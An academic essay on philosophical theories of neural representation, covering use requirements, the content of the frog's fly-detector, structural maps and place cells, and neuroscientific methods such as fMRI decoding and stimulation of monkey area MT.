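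On this definition, one state can have several users. A mouse uses its internal map to get home, while one area of its visual cortex uses the output of another to identify an object. A user can also be outside the animal. A bird that pretends to be injured to lead a predator away from its chicks uses the predator's representation of the bird as easy prey. But this works only because the predator is using that representation for its own purposes.

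A state can represent different things for different users. If engineers use the electrical activity of someone's brain as a password, the activity serves to identify her, whatever it represents in her brain. So we can't infer that a state represents something for an animal just because a scientist has found a use for it. For the same reason, scientists who want to know what a brain represents often use only decoders that the brain itself could implement.

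### The firing pin

When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and the gun goes off. The pin's position carries information about the trigger. That is why it affects what happens next, and even why the pin is there. But it seems absurd to say that the pin represents the trigger as pulled.

This example comes from Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*. Ramsey thinks that philosophers have focused too much on what representations mean and too little on what job they do. He calls describing that job the "job description challenge". In his view, a state that responds reliably to one thing and causes another is only a relay. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives Ramsey's example of the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections without having the job of representing them. According to Ramsey, a state's content must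 be "in some way pertinent to how it is used".

Ramsey thinks that parts of a model can meet this standard. If a system works out what to do by manipulating an internal model of a situation, parts of the model have to stand for parts of the situation, or the procedure makes no sense. But many of the states neuroscientists call representations are only detectors. Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey's argument applies to the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex as well as to a Venus flytrap's mechanism for detecting prey. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak says that Ramsey would redescribe such states as causal relays and expects the science to carry on much as before.

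One could resist this conclusion in two ways. *Representation Re-construed* agrees that firing pins don't represent anything, but questions whether cognitive scientists call something a representation merely because it responds reliably to a stimulus. Other critics, whom Ward cites, think that a detector can be a genuine representation when it is part of a cognitive system. These critics need to explain what the rest of the system adds, since a firing pin is also part of a larger mechanism.

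### Shea's theory

Shea's account supplies one. He starts with what he calls a task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has a suitable history. An outcome is robust if the system achieves it in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions. The history can be one of natural selection, of learning from feedback, or of the outcome's having helped the individual organism to survive. (Intentional design can also supply a task function, but Shea mostly sets that case aside.)

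He imagines a simple device that can start from various places on a line and move to a point T, where it recharges its battery. One of its internal components, r, correlates with the device's position, and others allow it to compare this position with its destination and adjust its movement. To explain how the device keeps reaching T, we have to mention these correlations. If r corresponds to the wrong position, the device misses T, and we can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented where the device was.

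On this account, a state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state directly explains how the system performs its task. Shea's rough test is whether a stronger correlation would make success more likely. If r tracked the device's position more closely, the device would reach T more often. It would help less if r more closely tracked the intensity of the light on the device's sensor, because light matters only as a clue to position. Shea treats the test as evidence rather than a definition because it can give the wrong answer.

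The firing pin has no comparable role. It does one thing in response to one input, and we can explain everything it does by describing each push in turn. A system with a robust outcome reaches the same result from many starting points, through different sequences of causes. Describing any one sequence would leave out what all the sequences have in common, which is how the internal states relate to the destination. Shea accepts that robustness comes in degrees, so there may be no sharp line between a relay and a very simple representation.

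Shea describes his theory as in the spirit of Dretske's, but it doesn't require each state to cause a movement of its own. Several states can interact to produce the behaviour, which partly answers Ludwig's first objection. The theory also doesn't require a separate user for each representation. Areas of the primate visual system send signals back as well as forward, and one area can influence another by two routes, so it is often hard to say which part is using which. For Shea, it is enough that the states' interactions help the whole system perform its task. He thinks accounts of this kind apply equally well to deep neural networks.

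### Three readings of the requirement

The requirement that information be "used" could mean that something is using it now, that something could use it, or that it has the function of being used. Level 2 requires only that something could use the information. Level 3 requires actual use, and so does Ramsey's challenge, because he asks what a state does in the system. Millikan needs the third reading. A beaver's splash means danger even if no other beaver is near enough to hear it, because the function of the splash is to warn other beavers.

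Dretske and Shea both require actual use in the past as well as a function in the present. Dretske requires that states of the relevant kind came to control behaviour during learning, while Shea requires that the states' correlations help to explain how the system came to achieve its outcomes. Once that requirement is met, a particular occurrence of the state can represent something without affecting what the animal does.

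The second reading is the easiest to satisfy, and may be too easy. With a powerful enough decoder, or enough further learning, a system could use almost any information it carries, so Level 2 would differ little from Level 1. Researchers can prevent this by specifying a task and a type of decoder, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 includes no way to settle disagreements about which task and decoder to choose. The third reading avoids this problem but makes representation depend on history, so a creature that came into existence by chance five minutes ago would be a difficult case.

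### Information that nobody uses

Someone might memorise a sentence in a foreign language by its sound, without knowing what it means. The sentence doesn't help her understand people speaking the language until she has learned more. Baker and colleagues think that Level 3 misses what the stored sentence contributes to her learning, and that Level 2 suits the case better. But she could use her memory from the start to recite the sentence. A defender of actual use can therefore say that her memory at first represented a series of sounds, and only later represented, say, that the shop is closed. This seems right. The sentence meant this all along to people who spoke the language, but that isn't enough for her memory to represent it, since a parrot that learned to repeat the sentence wouldn't be thinking about a shop.

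A memory that its owner never acts on is more of a problem. Suppose a visitor keeps a door code in mind while he crosses a car park, then finds the door open. The code had no effect on what he did, but it would be strange to say he hadn't remembered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that his working memory was using the information even though his behaviour didn't reveal it. The third reading gives a simpler explanation. The function of working memory is to keep information available, and his did so whether or not he needed the code. The case of the timid man who does nothing about an insult is similar.

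Suppose a spinal injury has paralysed someone's arm. When she tries to pick up a cup, activity in her brain still corresponds to the movement she intends, but her muscles don't respond. If representation required an actual effect on outward behaviour, this activity would have stopped representing the movement when she was injured, even though her brain might be unchanged. On the third reading, the activity still has the function of guiding her arm, just as the damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin.

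Engineers can sometimes use activity of this kind to control a robotic arm. It would be odd to say that this use gives her intention its content, since the engineers chose the activity because it already corresponded to what she intended. Baker and colleagues describe research on macaques suggesting that such devices work best with well-established patterns of activity. They presume that these patterns became established by having effects downstream. If so, the activity that engineers can use depends partly on what the brain has used before.

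The woman's intention is an instruction, but not every cause of movement is. Ward argues that a state represents an instruction only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Her intention to pick up the cup could meet this condition, because she might have used either hand or approached the cup from another side. The firing of a nerve cell that makes one muscle contract doesn't meet it, so Ward counts the firing as a mere trigger, the counterpart of Ramsey's relay.

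The most general objection to a use requirement, made in *Representation and unexploited content*, is that a representation can have content that its owner can't yet exploit. The paper directs this objection at theories based on selected functions, and holds that any theory of content fit for cognitive science must allow for such cases. For example, a rat might build an internal map of a maze by following one route. The map may also show a short cut, even though the rat hasn't learned to plan short cuts. It seems plausible that the map already represents the short cut, and that this is why the rat will be able to take it once it has learned how.

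Theories based on function can account for some cases like this. Millikan's rule for bee dances gives a meaning to dances that no bee has performed, and Shea makes a similar point about the brain's system for estimating how many things there are. The system's activity varies systematically with number, so it can represent numbers larger than any it dealt with while acquiring its function. These replies work when a system already exploits the general scheme and the new content is another instance of it. They are less convincing if the rat needs an entirely new ability to use the short cut. A defender of the use requirement would then have to say that the map carries information about the short cut but doesn't yet represent it.

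### Does the use have to reach behaviour?

Behaviour is the easiest kind of use to observe, and Dretske's account of learning relies on it. But the door code and the paralysed arm show that a state can represent something even when it has no outward effect. Much brain activity also consists of one area responding to another, well before any movement. Baker and colleagues accept influence on later processing as a second kind of use, though they note that identifying it requires knowing, or assuming, which parts of the brain handle perception, memory and decisions.

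The requirement would exclude very little, however, if any influence on later processing were enough. Suppose each cell in a chain sets off the next, and the last has no effect on anything. Each cell responds to the information in the one before, but it is hard to see what any of them would be using it for. Internal use seems to count only when the later process has a task, and on the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea that task comes from something the whole system does or has done. A state can therefore represent something without ever affecting behaviour, as long as it belongs to a system that does affect behaviour. This is most plausible for perception and the control of movement. It is less clear for someone idly wondering how the sun will end, and Shea's theory does not cover beliefs, desires or conscious thought.

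## What settles which fact a state represents?

The leopard frog has nerve cells that fire when something small and dark moves across its field of vision. When they fire, the frog shoots out its tongue and usually catches a fly. It also snaps at passing airgun pellets. The frog uses the information these cells carry, so their firing meets the requirement in the previous section. But philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether the firing means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

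The answers differ on when the frog is mistaken. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the firing means "food", but right and just unlucky if it means "small dark moving thing". "Fly" and "food" also differ, since a frog that catches a small beetle has found food but not a fly.

### Eight steps to a meal

Teleosemantics looks for the answer in the frog's ancestry. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides a simplified account of how the mechanism helped earlier frogs into eight steps:

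1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision.
2. The speck casts an image on the frog's retina.
3. The frog's nervous system responds with a neural state that varies with the speck's position and velocity.
4. This state makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue in a particular direction.
5. The tongue meets the speck.
6. The frog catches the speck and swallows it.
7. The speck turns out to be an insect.
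8. The frog digests the insect, which makes it more likely to survive and breed.

All eight steps help to explain why frogs still have this mechanism. Suppose the neural state in step 3 represents whatever had to be the case for states of its kind to play their part in this history. There had to be an image on the retina, a speck, an insect and something nourishing, so there are at least four answers to what the state represents. The theory does rule out other answers, such as "pellet". Pellets may sometimes have set off the state, but no frog benefited from swallowing one.

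The same difficulty affects functions that have nothing to do with representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Karen Neander's example of antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes live on higher ground. The summer pasture is richer there, so they are healthier and have more young. All of these effects helped the haemoglobin to spread, so it is hard to say which one is its function.

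In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) adopts Martínez's idea, from *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, that each candidate meaning does better on a different measure. Suppose the frog's state occurs a hundred times. In 98 cases there is a small dark moving thing in front of the frog, and in 80 of those the thing is food. If the state means "small dark moving thing", it is true 98 times, but food is present in only about 82% of those cases. If it means "food", it is true only 80 times, but food is present every time it is true. The history of selection gives us no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

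### Fodor's charge

Fodor used the example of a frog that snaps at flies to argue that natural selection can't settle what a state represents. He imagined a place where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. A frog there eats equally well however we describe its food. We could say its detector's function is to find flies or to find small dark moving things. But if the detector's content depends on which description we choose, selection hasn't determined it.

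One reply is that two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy in which balls fall through smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they happen to be green. The toy selects the green balls because they are small, and painting them red would make no difference. Similarly, a fly feeds a frog because it contains nutrients, not because it belongs to a particular group of insects. I think this is a good answer to the claim that selection can't distinguish properties that occur together. However, it doesn't settle whether the frog's state represents "food" or "small dark moving thing", because both properties had effects that mattered. The darkness and movement set off the snap, and the nutrients kept the frog alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this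 problem would remain even if many small dark moving things were inedible.

Fodor also pressed a more radical version of the charge, based on Saul Kripke's argument that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. Every fly that a frog has caught was also "an insect before 2100 or a pellet after it", so perhaps the frog's state means that. Bergman accepts Millikan's reply that a content has to explain past successes, not just fit them. In his later paper he admits that one can invent equally odd explanations for the odd contents, such as one in which a researcher will feed any frog that swallows a pellet after 2100. He thinks supporters of teleosemantics may appeal to a distinction between natural and contrived similarities without explaining it. That is reasonable, since anyone who predicts that emeralds will still be green next year relies on the same distinction.

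### What would feed the frog

Millikan's theory, which starts with the user of a representation, yields the answer "food". The user here, the frog's tongue system, exists today because it fed earlier frogs. It fed them when there was food at the place to which the neural state corresponded. So the state means that there is frog food at that place now. (Bergman notes that Millikan has more recently taken a different view of the case.)

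One might object that small dark moving things also fed earlier frogs, because most such things were flies. Millikan answers that this explains the frogs' success only statistically. A frog survived because the things it swallowed were nourishing, and their colour and movement contributed nothing once they were in its stomach.

A more serious objection is that a frog needed more than food. It also needed oxygen and gravity. Millikan's defenders can exclude these from the content because they are present whether or not the state occurs. But the frog also needed the fly to be free of disease and no hungry crow to be nearby. Neander gives the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. Selection favoured such chases only because some of the females were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If every condition of success is part of the content, the male misrepresents the female when she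 is infertile or when a bat is about to eat her.

Millikan replies that a state can mean "uninfected food" only if the frog's visual system has the function of producing states that match uninfected food. It could have this function only if something reaching the frog's eye carried information about infection, and nothing does. Martínez objects that the frog's eye detects food only by detecting small dark moving things, most of which are food. If most of them are also uninfected, the eye seems to detect uninfected food in the same sense.

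The philosopher David Papineau tries to avoid the problem by asking what the tongue system does without help from the frog's other systems. He says it catches flying insects, so the state means "flying insect". Bergman asks why we shouldn't say instead that it catches non-poisonous flying insects, since the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a different worry. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so these kimu survive and the others don't. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf about, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski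 suggests that if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf, the kimu would run eagerly to join them.

Millikan accepts the result. She thinks the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never think that something was good to eat, because nobody can see nourishment. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But this makes the kimu sound more prudent than they are. Only "there is something red" predicts what they will do when someone moves the red things. Millikan's content, "there are no snorf here", explains why there are still kimu with this habit. Withrington similarly objects that contents based on benefit don't match those that ethologists, who study animal behaviour, ascribe to real animals on independent evidence.

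### What the frog's eye can detect

Neander's own theory covers only perception and similar states that don't involve concepts. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, summarises it as the view that a state represents a property if and only if it has the function of being caused by that property. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. The state therefore means something like "small dark moving thing".

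On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. Neander thinks it would be strange to say the frog has made an error when its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes even when nothing in their brains has gone wrong. She attributes these mistakes to learning and inference, which can lead to a false conclusion by a good method, whereas the frog doesn't infer that the pellet is food.

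The theory still allows the frog to misrepresent things. Frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs. The state's function is to occur in response to something small, but in these cases it occurs in response to something large.

*How Frogs See the World* (2012) recommends using an empirical test, instead of intuitions about frogs, to decide how frogs see the world. The test is whether the contents a theory assigns fit with scientific work on the subject. Neander has argued that the contents her theory assigns do. According to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents the surface features of objects first, and only later, if at all, the hidden properties that matter for survival. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the frog's visual system skips the first stage.

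I think this argument is strong if we want to know how the frog's brain finds its prey. It is weaker if we want to know why it makes sense for the frog to snap, because small dark moving things are of no use to a frog unless it can eat them.

### Magnets and light

Neander's theory has its own problem, which is to explain why the frog's visual state represents a small dark thing and not the pattern of light that reaches the frog's eye. The visual system responds to the thing only by responding to the light.

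Dretske's magnetic bacteria, from the previous section, are the simplest case of this difficulty. If selection favoured their magnets for indicating where there was no oxygen, it must also have favoured them for indicating the direction of the magnetic field, because they did the first by doing the second. Even if the bacteria had a second way of finding the sediment, such as a sensor for dim light, that wouldn't settle which fact their internal state represents. It could mean "magnetic north is this way, or the light is dimmer this way".

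This was why Dretske turned to learning. An animal that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to represent. A person can learn to recognise a dog by its bark, its smell or its lead hanging in the hall, and all that these have in common is the dog. Philosophers dispute whether this works. The proposal also seems to imply that perceptions that don't depend on learning can't represent anything at a distance. That is hard to accept, because someone who sees a chair walks over and sits down, which she wouldn't do if she represented only the light coming from it.

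Neander adds a condition to deal with the light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents the full theory, a perceptual state R represents C, and not something nearer such as the light from C, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to the nearer thing, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

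The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to small dark things, not the other way round. It doesn't respond to small dark things as a means of responding to food, because it doesn't respond to nourishment at all and so fails the first condition.

Price and Marc Artiga doubt whether the second condition is consistent with the idea behind the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes another objection to Todd Ganson. The visual system estimates how far away an object is partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't effects of it. If a state can represent only what causes it, these estimates don't represent distance, although vision scientists say they do.

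Two other proposals combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog's state means "small dark moving frog food", which includes every property that helped earlier frogs. Martínez argues that being small, dark and mobile so often goes with being nourishing because flies are a natural kind whose members share all these properties, so he takes the content to be something like "fly". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and offers another version of teleosemantics that also favours "fly".

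### Maps and place cells

All of these theories start by explaining what a single state represents. Others start with the relations between states, as in a map. On a road map of England, the dot for Oxford is closer to the dot for London than to the dot for Manchester, and the same is true of the cities. A reader learns much more from the arrangement of the dots than from any single dot.

A structural correspondence pairs each state in a set with one thing in the world, so that two states stand in a certain relation if and only if their counterparts stand in a corresponding relation. On a map, both relations are distances, one on paper and one on the ground, but the two relations needn't be of the same kind. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who defended a structural theory of mental representation in 2004, call this second-order resemblance. The relations among brain states could have the same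 pattern as the relations among the things they represent, even though the states don't look like those things.

Structure also gives an appealing account of error. In a 1996 book, Robert Cummins distinguishes what a representation represents from its target, which is what someone applies it to on a given occasion. If a tourist in Leeds navigates with a map of Bradford, the map still represents Bradford. The error is a mismatch between the map and the city she is using it for.

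Place cells are the favourite example in the brain. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, describes how neuroscientists came to regard these cells as part of a map, although a place cell on its own looks like a simple detector for one spot. Other neurons track the animal's heading and how far it has travelled. Together with grid cells, whose firing marks out the environment in a regular pattern, they let the brain keep track of where the animal is relative to places it has left.

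The relations between place cells also seem to match those between places. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to fire one after another as a rat runs past those spots, and neuroscientists have found that the cells sometimes fire in similar sequences when the rat is resting. Shea thinks this can amount to a structural correspondence. If the brain plans routes by following the links between cells, it relies on those links matching which places are near each other.

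This still leaves some questions about content open. Richmond mentions a debate over whether place cells represent where an animal is or which direction it intends to move. The same map could serve either purpose, just as a driver can point on a road map to where she is or where she is going.

### A hundred and twenty maps

The main difficulty for structural theories is that structural correspondences are very easy to find. Suppose a rat has five place cells, A to E, and is in a corridor with five places in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The first cell could be paired with any of the five places, the second with any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible pairings.

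Take one of these pairings at random:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | B | D | A | E | C |

We can call two cells "linked" if their places are next to each other. B is then linked to D, D to A, A to E, and E to C. These links match the layout of the corridor because we defined them that way. We could do the same for any of the 120 pairings, or with five pebbles instead of the cells. The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection of this kind against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we may choose any relation we like, two sets need little more than the same number of members to have the same structure.

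The obvious response is to allow only physical relations that already hold among the cells. Suppose that A and B tend to fire in close succession, as do B and C, C and D, and D and E, but no other pairs do. If this is the relation that counts, only two of the 120 pairings preserve the layout, with A to E standing for places 1 to 5 either in order or in reverse. We need something besides the structure to decide between these, such as the fact that A fires when the rat is at place 1. The structure also doesn't determine which corridor the cells represent, since they match any other row of five places equally well.

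Even physical relations are too plentiful to settle what a state represents. The five cells differ in size, age and distance from the rat's left ear. Their sizes might happen to match the heights of five trees in a park in Lisbon, but nobody thinks that the rat therefore represents the trees.

Many philosophers therefore conclude that a structural correspondence matters only if the system exploits it. Shea counts a relation between internal states as representational only if the system's processing is sensitive to that relation and what it corresponds to matters for the system's tasks. The rat's brain may respond to which cells fire in succession, and the nearness this corresponds to matters to a rat looking for food, but its brain doesn't respond to the relative sizes of the cells. Millikan also describes representations as matching the world in structure, but for her the match that counts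 is the one that explains how users of the representations succeeded in the past, so the countless other matches don't affect what is represented.

This means that use must help settle which fact a state represents. Cummins resisted that conclusion because he thought that deriving content from use leaves too little room for a system to use a representation wrongly. He was willing to accept that a representation represents everything with the same structure. But then the rat's cells represent every row of five things, and we still need the rat's use of the cells to explain why the corridor is the target.

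Structure still matters as well as use, because it helps to explain how the rat's map in the previous section could show a short cut that the rat had never taken. An account that considered only how each cell is used on its own couldn't explain this.

### Maps and detectors

Some philosophers doubt that structural representations are a distinct kind. A fuel gauge is a standard example of a detector, but the order of its needle positions also matches the order of the amounts of petrol, with higher positions indicating more. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that detectors generally have this feature. If so, Ramsey can't easily accept internal models as genuine representations while dismissing detectors as relays.

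Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski replied in 2017 that the structural match is relevant if changing how good it is would change how well the system does. Drivers would get lost, for example, if a road map showed half the towns in the wrong order. With a warning light that comes on when there are fewer than five litres of petrol left, the driver depends on its coming on at the right time. The light has two states and the tank has two conditions, so one can describe a structural match between them, but the description adds nothing to what we already knew about the light.

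This reply works well for the warning light, but the fuel gauge is less clear. A driver who fills up whenever the needle touches the red mark is using the gauge like a warning light. If she instead compares this morning's reading with tonight's to work out whether she can reach Glasgow, she also relies on the distances between needle positions. The distinction seems to be real, but to concern how someone uses a set of states rather than the states themselves. It is probably also a matter of degree, since a system can rely on more or fewer of the relations between states. A brain that planned routes through places the rat wasn't in would clearly be relying on such relations, because none of its cells would then be responding to the rat's presence in that cell's own place.

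### How much indeterminacy is too much?

Perhaps the frog's state has no single content. Dretske, Dennett and Papineau have said something like this about simple creatures, though Papineau later changed his mind. Bergman, who defends the idea at length, thinks it best explains why philosophers who know everything relevant about frogs still disagree about what the state represents. Their disagreement has limits, though, since nobody says that the state represents distant helicopters.

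In his 2021 paper, Bergman compares the frog's state to a vague word. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but people can use the word "bald" because it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. He also imagines a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A frog that could understand speech could still act on the sentence.

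The comparison with vagueness isn't perfect, as Bergman says. Some men are definitely bald, but a frog might have a state that is never definitely correct. This could happen if its food were always slightly too large to count as small and every small dark thing it met were a speck of dirt. In the 2024 paper he concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, and argues that the state is subject to several standards at once. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct by the standard that requires a speck and incorrect by the one that requires an insect.

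The drawback is that "Did the frog misrepresent the pellet?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer. Many philosophers think truth is all or nothing, and if so, a partly correct state can't simply be true or false. Bergman suggests correctness for states like the frog's may not be the same as truth. I don't find this troubling for frogs, because a biologist who knows what sets off the snap and what it is good for doesn't seem to be missing any further fact about the frog.

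But not every kind of indeterminacy is acceptable in a theory. Bergman points out that the frog's candidates complement each other, since a thing can be a speck, an insect and food at once. The 120 pairings of cells with places conflict. When cell A fires, one pairing implies that the rat is at place 1 and another that it is at place 3, and a rat that represented both wouldn't know where it was. A theory also shouldn't leave open a question that an experiment can answer. Gobbo and colleagues, for example, used the first trial of the day to separate the rewarded well from the rat's destination. No similar experiment would help with the frog, because everyone already agrees that it will snap at the pellet.

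It would be more worrying if human beliefs were equally indeterminate. Bergman argues that they aren't, because people use their beliefs in inference. A woman can believe that there is a small dark moving thing on her plate, wonder whether it is a fly, and decide that it isn't food. She has separate states for these three contents and reasons from one to another, while the frog has a single state in place of all three.

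But inference may not rule out every alternative. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan points out that any natural relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and "cow stages", brief temporal slices of cows. Anyone who sees, milks or runs away from a cow does the same to one of its stages, and for every inference about cows there seems to be a matching one about stages. Egan thinks neither information nor selected functions are enough to give a state the precise content we normally assume it has.

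## How can used information be told from unused information in a brain?

Suppose activity in a monkey's brain carries information about which way some dots are moving. If representation requires use, we also need to know whether anything in the brain uses it, and nobody can observe this directly. Experimenters can look for the information in recordings, check whether it varies with the monkey's successes and mistakes, or interfere with the cells that carry it.

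### The decoder's dictum

The usual way to look for information is neural decoding. Suppose volunteers look at striped patterns that tilt left or right during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes follow neural activity. If researchers measure 100 voxels in the visual cortex, each viewing gives 100 numbers. They use some of the viewings to train a linear decoder, which predicts the tilt from a weighted sum of these numbers, and test it on the rest. If it identifies the tilt more often than chance would allow, the activity carries information about the tilt.

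Many neuroscientists conclude that the activity represents the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. The dictum is that decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. The rationale is that many models of the brain assume a neuron weights its inputs and adds them up, so a linear decoder seems to do roughly what the next neuron does. For the same reason, researchers distrust more powerful, non-linear decoders, which might extract information that no part of the brain could.

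Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "greedy" too, because they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, cells that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns. A typical fMRI voxel is too coarse to resolve single columns, so it is not entirely clear why tilt can be decoded from fMRI at all. The decoder might depend on slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, on large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the striped patch the subject sees. So although V1 does represent tilt, the decoder may not be using the activity that represents it.

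Decoding can also be more accurate in an area that is less specialised for the decoded feature. Most cells in the middle temporal area (MT), which specialises in motion, respond to particular directions, while fewer than half of V1's cells are sensitive to motion. Yet in fMRI results that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Nor does a failure to decode show that the information is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI of certain areas in macaques, although single-cell recordings show that those areas strongly represent it.

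It can also be unclear which fact a decoder has found. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to tell living from non-living things. After she dies, a colleague finds her pictures and brain scans and supposes that the experiment was about size, because all the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large. The colleague trains a decoder for size, and it works equally well on the same patterns. A new experiment with elephants and teaspoons would separate the two properties, but Gessell and colleagues argue that some further property could always coincide with whichever one the new results favoured. This is another case of the content problem, which better decoding doesn't remove.

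### Correct and incorrect trials

*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes information available to an experimenter from information that the cortex receives and uses. One way to look for information the cortex uses is to compare people's correct and incorrect trials on a task. If the brain relies on a pattern of activity, that pattern should be clearer on the correct trials.

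Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, compared brain activity on correct and incorrect trials while people judged the shapes of objects. They could decode an object's category both from early visual areas, which form maps of the visual field, and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. But the pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the later area. They concluded that the brain reads out only some patterns of activity during the task.

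The result is good evidence that decodable patterns can differ in their relation to behaviour, but weaker evidence that the early patterns went unused. The later area gets much of its information from the early areas. If people's mistakes arose between the two, the early patterns would look the same on correct and incorrect trials even though the later area depended on them. A stronger pattern on correct trials doesn't prove use either, because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, an area can carry information that reliably correlates with the information the brain uses without being its source.

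They therefore propose a stricter link with behaviour, in which researchers use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the way patterns of activity are arranged, rather than asking only whether a decoder succeeds. If each voxel is a dimension, each pattern is a point in a space, and a linear decoder draws a boundary through that space. Models of perceptual judgement predict that people respond more slowly when the evidence lies close to the boundary between two answers. Carlson and Ritchie found that people did categorise an object faster when its pattern of brain activity was further from the decoder's boundary. Sha and colleagues compared the distances between patterns with people's ratings of how similar various animals and objects were. In the brain areas where the two matched, both seemed to reflect a gradual scale from less to more animate.

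If the arrangement of activity patterns in a brain area predicts behaviour, that is better evidence of use than successful decoding alone, because the arrangement is the format in which the information occurs. Ritchie and colleagues say only that this approach offers a way forward. An area that merely received a copy of another area's activity could have the same arrangement and predict the same reaction times. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the activity in the area and see whether the behaviour changes.

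### Pushing the dots to the left

Experiments on how monkeys judge motion are among the most thorough attempts to tell used information from unused information in a brain. A monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots. Some move together, say to the left, while the rest appear at random, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenter makes the task harder by reducing the proportion that move together.

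Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe three kinds of experiment on area MT. One kind tested whether its cells carry enough information to account for a monkey's judgements. For each of 60 cells, the researchers calculated how accurately an observer could judge the direction of motion by comparing that cell's firing with that of an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction. They then found the threshold, which is the proportion of moving dots at which this observer would be right 82% of the time. The threshold was 4.4% for one typical cell and 6.1% for the monkey. For 76% of the cells, it was within a factor of two of the monkey's. So a single cell often carried about as much information as the monkey's behaviour displayed.

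Newsome and colleagues also destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin. The next day, in the part of the visual field served by the damaged tissue, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. It did as well as before on the other side, and just as well at judging the tilt of faint stripes. But the researchers recognized that this didn't prove the brain uses MT's signals about direction, because MT might only supply a steady background drive that some other area needs to work.

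Stimulation can test that possibility. Cells in MT that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a weak current from an electrode can activate mainly cells with one preference. The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys, switching on the current in half of the trials for as long as the dots were visible. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of the sites, and at 29 of those it made them choose the cells' preferred direction more often. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move that way, and in another the equivalent figure was 20.1%. Stimulating two sites with opposite preferences, only a quarter of a millimetre apart, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

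A background drive wouldn't explain why the effect depended on the cells' preferred direction. The current probably didn't just move the monkeys' eyes either, because the targets' positions varied widely between experiments and the effect largely vanished when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells covered. The best explanation is that later parts of the brain respond to firing in these cells as a sign of motion in a particular direction. This is the kind of use that matters for representation, in which a state has an effect because of the information it carries.

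### Silencing two areas

To judge the dots, the monkey has to combine moment-to-moment evidence of motion over a second or so and choose a target. The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, looked like a good place for this to happen because it contains cells that fire while a monkey is planning to look at a particular spot. Recordings that began with Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, showed that these cells' firing gradually rises or falls as the monkey watches the dots, and does so faster when the motion is stronger. LIP therefore seemed to be adding up evidence from MT. However, *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* (2026) notes that correlations can't distinguish cells that accumulate evidence from cells that read out a total accumulated elsewhere.

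Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) found evidence that LIP activity affects monkeys' choices. When they stimulated LIP cells, monkeys more often chose the target in the part of the visual field those cells covered. The monkeys also chose that target faster and the opposite one more slowly. But the current could have activated other areas connected to LIP.

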